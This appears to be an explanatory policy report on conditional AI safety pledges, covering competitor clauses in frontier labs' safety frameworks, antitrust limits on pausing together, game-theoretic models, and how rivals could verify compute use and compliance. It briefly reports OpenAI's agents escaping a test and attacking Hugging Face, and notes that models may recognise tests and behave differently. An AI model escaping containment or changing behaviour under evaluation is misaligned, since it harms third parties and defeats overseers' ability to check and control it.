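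The EU's offer made clear what the EU would do, but not what would trigger it. It gave no figure for any other country, and "comparable" could mean several things. At the end of 2009, for instance, the United States offered a cut of about 17% from 2005 levels, which was roughly 4% from 1990, the EU's base year. Japan offered 25% from 1990 levels, on condition that all major economies joined a fair and effective agreement, so the EU's and Japan's offers each depended on the other's commitment.

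Clearer wording might not have changed the result. The extra 10 percentage points amounted to about 1% of world emissions, which gave other countries little reason to transform their energy policies. The vague formula kept EU governments behind a single offer, though some wanted 30% and others, such as Poland's, opposed it. But it gave other countries no way to know what would have satisfied the EU.

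### Costly signals in AI

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this theory to AI early on. It covers four kinds of cost. Public commitments to test models tie a developer's hands, while investment in testing facilities is a sunk cost. Installment costs, such as those of continuing verification or accounting for the use of chips in data centres, fall due later. Reducible costs, such as investment in interpretable models, come at the start, but the signaller can recover some of them through its later conduct.

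Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* tested all four in experiments. Each could improve credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs could also do so when the costs were low. This is encouraging for a company that can't afford an expensive signal, though the results may not carry over to executives or governments with billions at stake.

The rival must also be able to see the sacrifice when it is deciding what to do. Anthropic finished training a first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. Anthropic probably lost an early lead in the market by waiting. But competitors mostly learned of the delay afterwards, so it could not have affected what they did in 2022. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises three further questions about a signal of good intentions: how easily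 a developer can fake it, how much its meaning depends on context, and how that meaning changes once developers have an incentive to send it. Publishing safety tests, for example, is weak evidence of sincerity once every developer does it.

A more recent paper, *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), is less optimistic about states. It examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use overwhelming AI power to threaten their survival, and it finds sunk costs poorly suited to this. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from keeping its adversaries calm until it dominates them, so it will take the same costly step. In the earlier example, the share of insincere parties taking that step would rise from 10% to 80% or more, and belief in a party's sincerity would stay at 50% or fall. Installment costs have the same flaw, because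 the state incurs them however it behaves.

Tying one's hands with a public promise has other weaknesses. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gains from it, and once a state dominates the others, it has less reason to fear their anger. The country's leaders or their aims may also change after the announcement. Patell and Guest therefore regard diplomacy as a supplement to costlier measures, although regular contact can at least renew old assurances. They are more hopeful about diplomacy when adversaries doubt that such dominance is possible, because a modest increase in confidence might then be enough.

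They see more promise in reducible costs such as escrow, where a party hands over assets and gets them back only if it keeps its word. In the payoff table from Gan's paper, the temptation to advance alone is 0.7. If a party would lose a deposit worth more than that, it does better by keeping its promise, even in a single round. If advancing alone were worth 10, the deposit would have to exceed 7.5. Someone must also hold the deposit where the depositor can't seize it, which is easier to arrange for a company than for a state that may soon overpower everyone else.

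These objections are weaker against a promise to pause for a few months. A party that breaks it may gain a lead, but seldom the power to ignore everyone else, so a step that requires sacrifice can still separate sincere from insincere parties. CSET warns, however, that messages from governments and companies can contradict each other. If a company offers to pause while its government promises to win the race, a foreign rival has good reason to give more weight to the government's promise.

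### What a pause reveals about the speaker

A company that announces a pause may signal to competitors that it is far enough ahead to pause or has found something alarming in its newest model, while one that calls for a pause may look as if it is falling behind. Governments have the same problem, with more at stake. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* describes a country that faces one adversary inclined to attack if it is weak and another inclined to strike first if it is growing strong. Under some conditions, the country does best to reveal nothing. A government worried about both kinds of rival might likewise avoid announcing a pause.

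Saying nothing does not always hide the truth, though. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an AI system knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can reveal which. If the defender is strong, the system has to say so, because an attacker would take silence as a sign of weakness and launch a major attack, reducing the defender's payoff from 3 to 0. Silence can hide the defender's strength or weakness only if the system commits beforehand to stay silent in both cases.

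Someone drafting a pause can use the same remedy. A company can publish its condition well before it applies, when nobody knows which company it will affect. If every company reports on the same day each month, the timing of any one report reveals little. The reports can also go to an outside auditor who publishes only whether each company kept to the limit, not how capable its models are.

### A vague pledge rewritten

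In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he could be sure that all his rivals would join it. He answered, "I think so", as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Hassabis made no promise, but his answer could be reworded as a pledge, "We would pause if every other competitor did." A version that a competitor could test might read as follows, with illustrative numbers.

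> For six months from 1 March 2027, we will not start or continue any training run above 10²⁷ operations, whether or not we plan to release the model. Runs that build on one another count as one. This promise takes effect if the four companies named below publish the same promise by 1 February. Each company will give its computing records to the auditor named below by the fifth of every month. By the tenth, the auditor will publish whether each company has kept to the limit. A company that has not supplied its records counts as over the limit. If a company is over the limit and has not corrected this within 14 days of the auditor's report, we may resume training, and we will announce the date we do so.

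The revised wording names four companies instead of saying "every other competitor", so a newcomer can't end the pause by accident, although one that grew quickly could make it pointless. The pause starts on the same date for every company, so none has to stop first. The limit covers internal models, and the auditor, not the company making the announcement, decides whether a company has exceeded it. The announcement deliberately uses "may" to leave the response open, so the company making it can overlook a minor breach.

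A limit on training runs would not cover progress from better algorithms or from using more computing power to run existing models. The companies would also need legal advice before publishing matching promises, given the antitrust problem. But on 2 February a competitor would know whether the pledge had taken effect, and on 11 April it could check whether all five companies had kept the pledge in March.

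## Judging the conditions in AI companies' pledges

AI companies rarely word their safety promises as precisely as the rewritten pledge above. Anyone who wants to rely on such a promise can ask what triggers the condition, who judges whether it has been triggered, on what evidence, and what happens then.

Most company safety policies consist of if-then commitments. A company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. This condition concerns the company's own model. A competitor clause adds a second condition, about what other developers do, and usually lets the company do less if they do less.

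In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) describes if-then commitments as early drafts that companies test, find faults in and improve. He suggests that critics should pay less attention to missing rigour and more to how often companies revise their policies. This is sensible advice about safeguards, which improve with experience, but it is less helpful to a rival, who needs to know that the promise will still hold after the rival has done its part.

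### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund, writing for the research institute GovAI. An earlier version of the policy let Anthropic deploy a new model only if the model was well short of the capabilities that called for stronger safeguards, or if Anthropic had put those safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing more. If Anthropic could not get the safeguards ready in time, it was supposed to pause.

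Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception for what others did. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would then argue for regulation to the US government. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle. But the exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pause was binding.

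Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic will, on its own, keep at least its existing "ASL-3" protections on models that could help make chemical or biological weapons. These include filters on what the model will answer, limits on who can use it, and security against theft. Anthropic will also publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. If a model becomes capable of serious sabotage, Anthropic will describe what the model can do and how the company monitors it.

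Anthropic's stronger safety measures now depend on what competitors do. They include security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model and, once a model passes certain thresholds, a strong argument that it does not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will work towards these measures but does not promise to adopt them if competitors do not. It does promise a serious effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard works better and the cost is comparable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* says that in practice, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better.

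Anthropic's old and new policies both depend on what competitors do. The old policy started with strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did not have similar ones. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic strengthens if other companies strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Suppose two companies would each accept strong security if the other did. Under the old clause, both would start with strong security and have no grounds to weaken it, whereas under the new one, both would start with weak security and wait for the other to strengthen first. The new clause resembles a version of tit-for-tat that opens by advancing instead of cooperating, and two players using it never cooperate. The old clause has a different weakness, which is that one careless developer can give all the others grounds to lower their safeguards.

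Later revisions did more to change who checks Anthropic's judgements. According to Anthropic, an April 2026 version lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, request outside review of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still keeps the commitments related to competitors in a separate appendix. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

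Events in November 2026 tested the research threshold, which version 3.0 defined as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and the policy together and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

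Crossing the threshold has modest consequences. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap, which it says are not hard commitments. The earlier policy set a lower threshold for automated research, and crossing it required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. A policy can therefore have a fairly clear trigger, and even an outsider who can judge whether it has been met, but still require little of the company.

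### Whether a conditional promise is still a promise

Besides the fear of falling behind less careful developers, Anthropic cites the old policy's incentive to overlook danger as a main reason for the change. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so staff had a motive to find that it hadn't.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, gives a somewhat different account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, or better coordination as a key aim of such policies. He accepts that a slowdown might be right if the rest of the industry were sure to join, but finds this implausible. On his account, Anthropic is explaining why it won't take certain steps alone, and is hardly offering its competitors a bargain.

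In May 2025 Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects AI companies to spend a long time in this position, and his best argument is that a company that paused in it would mostly look as if it were crying wolf. He also argues that a policy can be useful without being ironclad. Anthropic's old policy got busy departments across the company to work together on making models harder to trick into helping with weapons.

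Critics reply that people had relied on the promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to choose between the promise and its business, but thinks the company broke its word and made later agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. In a second post, thezvi advises readers to treat the new version as a plan of action, not a set of commitments. Readers also disagreed about what the original idea was. One reader of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed to an earlier description of if-then commitments, which said that developers would delay if needed, without adding "unless others don't". But the same description also warned that such commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone.

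Williams and Freund were at first critical of Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but came to view it more favourably. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, though it thought it would lose its influence by doing so. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise openly, as it did. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they regret losing the signal that a pause would have sent, since a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release won't have the same effect. They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as keeping a minimum number of staff on its safety goals or requiring board approval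 before it deploys very capable models.

The critics are right about the stronger safeguards. A conditional commitment is still a commitment if a competitor can work out what it would have to do to bring it into force. But if the requirement is that "other companies" adopt strong security, a competitor can't tell how many others have to join or whether its own decision would make any difference. It also has to trust Anthropic's judgment of whether Anthropic has a clear lead. The criticism is less fair to the rest of the policy, because the existing protections and regular risk reports don't depend on what other companies do.

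Williams and Freund also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic has since campaigned more for such rules. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

### Competitor clauses at other companies

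The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the situation has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

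OpenAI's clause is better drafted than the exception in Anthropic's second version. OpenAI still judges whether the condition is met, but it has to announce its decision, which gives a competitor accused of carelessness a chance to rebut the accusation. OpenAI also can't drop its safeguards altogether.

The first of the clause's two weaknesses is that the least careful developer sets the standard. Suppose safeguards can be scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI is at 80, and a rival releases a dangerous system at 40. The clause would let OpenAI drop to 41. If it did, a third company whose policy lets it respond to any competitor without equivalent safeguards could cite two such competitors instead of one.

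The second weakness is the test of whether an adjustment adds meaningfully to the overall risk. Suppose the first release creates a 5% chance of a catastrophe, and four other companies respond by relaxing their safeguards, each adding half a percentage point. Each can say its share is small compared with the 5%, but together they raise the chance to 7%. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework, so a competitor should check the current text before relying on it.

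Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 has a looser condition. The company writes that some safeguards are worth much less to society unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others do. The company is honest about the incentives, but it does not specify how many other developers would have to adopt the safeguards.

Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on its list. If a competitor's model already enables the same catastrophe, Meta's model arguably no longer does so uniquely. The framework therefore has much the same effect as an explicit competitor clause.

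Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if the project was likely to succeed. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI would presumably judge both the project's odds and whether the project shares its values. OpenAI would then be judging a close competitor at the time when it had the most to lose by giving way.

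| Clause | Trigger | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | It may lower its own and must press for regulation |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Others adopt stronger safeguards, or Anthropic has a clear lead | Anthropic | It adopts stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI, in public | It may lower its own, but not to the rival's level |
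| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others do not adopt similar safeguards | Google DeepMind | It may not adopt them either |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model does not uniquely enable a catastrophe | Meta | It need not stop development |
| OpenAI, 2018 charter | A safety-conscious project is close to artificial general intelligence | Presumably OpenAI | It stops competing and helps |

In every row, the company that benefits from a finding also makes it. None of the clauses lets a competitor ask for a ruling.

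### The pledges of July to November 2026

"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter of July 2026, calls for tools to pace automated AI research but contains no promise to slow down. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The letter is still relevant to conditional promises because they need such tools too.

Amodei's essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", went further, but only in part. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguishes the first of his three steps, a commitment to give outside evaluators a permanent place inside Anthropic, from the second and third, which were demands on others.

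| Step or measure | What it depended on | State by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Nothing | Six METR researchers had started by October |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | Promised after Anthropic's pledge | OpenAI has repeated the principle; access falls short of an employee's |
| Joint limits among companies in democracies | Other companies, governments and a waiver from competition law | Still a proposal |
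| Limits agreed with China | Washington and Beijing | Still a proposal |
| Six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model | Nothing | Under way until January |

Soon after the essay appeared, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also promised to let in evaluators, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. One company had taken an unconditional and fairly burdensome step, and its main rival made a similar promise within hours. The timing does not prove that the first caused the second. OpenAI had reasons of its own to invite scrutiny, since its agents had escaped from a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Holland & Knight report that OpenAI had also paused part of its training after the incident, which was a response to its own conduct rather than a rival's.

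Amodei thinks hiring can spread one company's safety measures to others without a bargain. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies usually take more interest in the practice. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes this and points out that recruits may praise the practice simply to fit in at Anthropic.

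Anthropic has largely carried out its first step. The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report. METR may publish its findings without permission. Anthropic can request the removal of only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of three levels need permission to publish.

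thezvi writes that the companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them an employee's full access, because they have intellectual property to protect. A separate project, METR's November report on the pace of research at Anthropic, met the same difficulty. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster.

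A competitor also has to believe that the evaluator is independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation co-founded by Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic and is married to its president. It adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and none of this shows that its findings are wrong. But an evaluator that one company pays or has close ties to is a poor choice to judge a promise that several competitors are supposed to trust.

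On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, announcing restraint that did not depend on competitors. Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is still short enough for a company near the front to take on alone, so it does not need to be conditional on what rivals do.

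Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on later ones. Amodei proposes a law covering all frontier developers that would set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The two rules differ in detail, but the difference of 46 to 76 days is a rough measure of the extra restraint Anthropic offers only if its competitors are bound too.

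Amodei presents the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so a competitor can't count on them after January. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise doesn't mention competitors, yet it does badly on the four questions. The trigger is Anthropic's own belief, Anthropic is the judge, and Amodei did not say what evidence would change its mind. thezvi doubts that the company would notice in time. He would like Amodei to state whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. An answer would at least let the others know whether there is an offer to accept.

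### Pausing together without breaking competition law

In Alaga and Schuett's 2023 scheme for coordinated pausing, a failed safety test triggers the pause, rather than a rival's announcement. The developer of the failed model pauses certain work on it, and the others pause related work when they learn of the failure. The developers then study the danger and take precautions, and resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

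Under the scheme, the developer whose model failed has to stop first. But this also gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly or keep a failure quiet, as Anthropic's old thresholds did. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who can make a developer pause. Developers either pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, all hire the same auditor, or pause because the law requires it.

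Competition law treats these versions differently. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it generally leaves a company free to decide alone how fast to develop its products. Anthropic's six-week delay therefore carries little antitrust risk. A contract between competitors to pause carries the most. A shared auditor helps keep the companies' commercial secrets separate, but the companies have still agreed to obey the auditor. A pause required by statute doesn't depend on an agreement between the companies.

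A conditional promise is something between a decision made alone and a contract. A company that says "We will pause if you do" is asking its competitor for a reply, and once the competitor replies, a court may see an offer and an acceptance. The promise is useful because the rival's answer brings it into force, but this also makes it look like an agreement. A company can lower the risk by making its promise to the government, or by tying it to a published safety standard instead of a named competitor's output. Either change also makes the promise less clear to the competitor.

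Miller (2026) notes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for a waiver so that competing companies could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Existing law offers less than that, and Holland & Knight find only partial protection in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act has courts weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harms, and it lowers the damages a venture faces if it loses in court after notifying the government. But Congress wrote it for companies that want to do research together, whereas a pacing agreement would commit them to doing less research. Holland & Knight also mention directors' duties to shareholders, which Anthropic has to take more seriously since it listed on the stock market on 19 November. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, though one day's trading is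 weak evidence of how investors would react to a longer delay.

Opponents of a waiver have reasonable concerns. Il Foglio points out that three fierce competitors who agreed on the need to regulate the speed of their products would be called a cartel in any other industry. The American Conservative expects the costs of regulation to fall hardest on newcomers. A drafter can address part of these concerns by giving the agreement an end date, limiting it to models above a high threshold, and keeping prices and customers out of the discussions. It is harder to answer the objection that a pause preserves established companies' lead, because those companies would have less reason to join a pause that let others catch up.

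### When promises survive without sanctions

If companies can't easily bind one another, it matters whether voluntary promises last on their own. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers who race for a prize and choose between safe and careless work. Careless work is s times as fast, but with probability p it causes a disaster and the developer loses everything. Two safe developers share the prize, while a careless developer beats a safe one. Developers tend to copy those who do better.

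If the prize is large compared with everything earned along the way, and the prize per unit of time at safe speed counts as 1, the payoffs are

C = 1/2, T = s(1 − p), R = s(1 − p)/2, S = 0.

Both developers are better off safe than careless (C > R) if p exceeds 1 − 1/s. Once p exceeds 1 − 1/(2s), C exceeds T and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. But copying leads developers to safe work only if C + S > T + R, meaning that safety does better against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or careless. This holds if p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If careless work is 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), these thresholds are 33%, 67% and 78%.

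| Chance of disaster from careless work | What is better for both | What developers end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Speed | Careless work |
| 33% to 67% | Safety | Careless work (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 67% to 78% | Safety | Mostly careless work (trust dilemma) |
| Above 78% | Safety | Mostly safe work |

A promise that developers can break without penalty may help in the third row but not in the second. In the fourth, developers would mostly have worked safely without it.

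Making a pledge conditional helps against developers who openly refuse to make it. With a 50% chance of disaster, C is 0.5, T is 0.75 and R is 0.375. Suppose developers who have made the pledge work safely only with others who have made it too. A developer who refuses then gets 0.375 against them, less than the 0.5 they get from one another. But a developer who makes the pledge and breaks it gets 0.75. To remove that temptation, breaking the pledge has to lower the developer's payoff by more than 0.25, a third of what it expects to get by cheating.

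Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) add such a penalty in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Developers choose whether to promise to work safely, and only those who break a promise are punished, by their peers or an institution. In the short races they study, this leads to good outcomes at every level of risk. Punishing all careless work does worse when the risk is low, because it slows developers whose speed would have benefited society.

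The model assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer who causes it. If an AI catastrophe also hits the careful company, that company's payoff from restraint while its rival races falls below zero, and voluntary safety is harder to sustain than the table suggests. The sanction also has to be larger than what a company gains by cheating, which for a frontier developer could be the lead in the whole industry.

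Company policies have so far relied on the risk of embarrassment to discourage breaches. Anthropic says that missing its roadmap goals would reflect poorly on it. It lost some trust when it dropped its promise to pause, but nine months later it completed the largest stock market listing on record. The evaluators inside Anthropic can make a breach more embarrassing by publishing it, but how much that harms the company depends on whether its customers, staff and regulators respond.

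## Finding out whether the rival has complied

A party needs to find out early enough to respond whether its rival is meeting the condition, because neither a trade penalty nor public embarrassment deters a breach that nobody discovers. How hard it is to check compliance depends on which part of the rival's AI work the condition covers.

### What an outsider can see

The table runs from what is easiest to check to what is hardest.

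| | How others can check it in 2026 | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and large data centres | Satellite images, building permits, sales records | The rival may have hidden a site |
| Power use | Electricity records | Other industries draw steady power too |
| Released models | Anyone with access can test them | The developer may be keeping a better one |
| Safety practice | Published reports, resident auditors, signed statements by staff | A developer can run every test and ignore the results |
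| Internal models | Evaluators with inside access | The developer may not show them every model |
| Algorithms | Code reviews, interviews, whistleblowers | Small experiments leave little trace |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split the checking of chips into three tasks: stopping inspected data centres from breaking the rules, ensuring that new chips go only to inspected data centres, and finding the chips already elsewhere. They expect the first two to be technically feasible. Inspectors inside a data centre can cut the power as a last resort. New chips are traceable because very few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all advanced AI chips, three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines.

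Finding existing chips is harder. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but it has matched only 15% of the total to particular buildings, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

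A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that sorted satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better than the open research behind these estimates.

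A hidden site matters more when the limit on training compute is lower. Suppose each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A secret site with 100,000 of them would need more than nine months for a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the limit in the rewritten pledge above, and a site with 10,000 would need eight years. But one draft treaty that Koopmanschap and Barten examine sets its limit at 10²⁴ operations, which 1,000 chips would reach in a month.

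Electricity records can help inspectors confirm what satellite images show, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too, which makes them hard to tell apart from data centres by this pattern alone. US officials have identified 137 large cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Inspectors would also need help from the rival's electricity companies, and the rival's government can block it.

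Algorithms are at the bottom of the table because the experiments behind them can run on very few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that would find every cluster of that size, though researchers need more chips to learn whether an idea still works at scale. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can do such research, so whistleblowers and interviews are among the better tools. These tools will become less useful if AI systems take over most of the research, because fewer people will know about it.

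Scher also proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on large declared clusters, looking for methods that were unknown before the agreement. A secret project could still invent such methods, but using them on its country's biggest clusters would risk discovery.

Safety practices are somewhat easier to check if the developer cooperates. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, and AI developers could accept similar auditors. A cheaper option is for several employees from different departments to sign a statement that the company is complying. Scher thinks such statements would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

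### Why compute is easier to check than capability

A data centre takes up space and gives off heat, so outsiders may be able to detect it. They have to infer a model's capability from tests, which require access to the model. Testing a rival's released models shows only the minimum the rival can do, because it may have a better model that it has not released.

Tests also can't show how much better one model is than another once scores approach the maximum. If one model solves 97 of 100 tasks and its successor solves 99, the successor may be slightly or vastly better. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, and Scher writes that evaluators lack methods that work reliably when this happens. Passing a test shows that a model can do something, but a model that fails may be able to do it too. Scher therefore treats an unexplained jump in test scores as a reason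 to investigate, not as proof of a breach.

These faults mostly lead outsiders to underestimate a rival's capability, which is what a rival cheating on an agreement to hold back wants.

Hidden AI models also make pacing harder to sustain. In the version of Fudenberg and Koh's model where new capabilities stay secret for a fixed time before deployment, a rival that discovers cheating late can never close the gap, because neither firm can exceed full speed.

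The result depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous racing is. If the hazard is below the lower of the two cutoffs given earlier, pacing fails however short the delay. If it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can last however long the delay, because the firms fear disaster enough to hold back anyway. If it is between the cutoffs and never rises above the upper one, pacing lasts only when the delay is short enough.

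For example, this calculation uses the profits and speeds from the paper's worked example, cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, and a constant hazard above the safety threshold. If the hazard is 0.9, pacing survives a delay of up to the time a racing firm would need to multiply its profit by 3.4 while its rival stood still. If the hazard is 0.7, the limit is the time needed to multiply profit by only 1.5 (both figures are calculated from the paper's formulas). Firms that see less danger therefore need to know more about each other's unreleased models.

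Fudenberg and Koh's suggested remedy is to have evaluators inside the companies, like METR's at Anthropic, who can report progress before deployment. Their model may understate the problem, because it treats AI systems as harmless until they are deployed, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Gan calculates how much monitoring an agreement to pause would need. The danger is a breakout, in which one party secretly advances while the other keeps to the pause. The injured party has a limited time, called the response window, to answer a breakout before it becomes decisive. The game uses the payoffs from the first table above and has five steps.

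1. The leader proposes how intensively the two countries will monitor each other, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race and get 1.0 each (R).
2. If it accepts, each country pays for the monitoring in advance. Monitoring with intensity m, the average number of findings per month while a breakout is under way, costs each country 27m.
3. Each country decides in secret whether to pause or advance. If both pause, each gets 2.5 (C), less the cost of monitoring.
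4. If one country alone advances, inspectors may discover it at any moment. The discovery is random and is no likelier in a later month than in an earlier one.
5. If the discovery comes within the response window, the injured country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Otherwise the country that broke out gets 3.2 (T) and the other gets 0.6 (S).

Let q be the detection probability, the chance that inspectors discover a real breach in time. A country that breaks out expects q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2. It has already paid for the monitoring, so that cost does not affect its choice. Pausing is at least as good when

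q ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) = 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

With a response window of w months, q is 1 − e^(−mw). Substituting this gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout. The most that a country will accept follows from its gain from cooperation, because it would rather race than pay more than C − R for monitoring. An agreement therefore needs an intensity m that satisfies

**(1/w) × ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] ≤ m ≤ (C − R)/27.**

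At the start of the pause, w is 12 months, so m must lie between 0.032 and 0.056. At the lower bound, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout, much longer than the response window. But they would have a 32% chance of discovering it within 12 months, which is enough to make a breakout unprofitable. This monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still better than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

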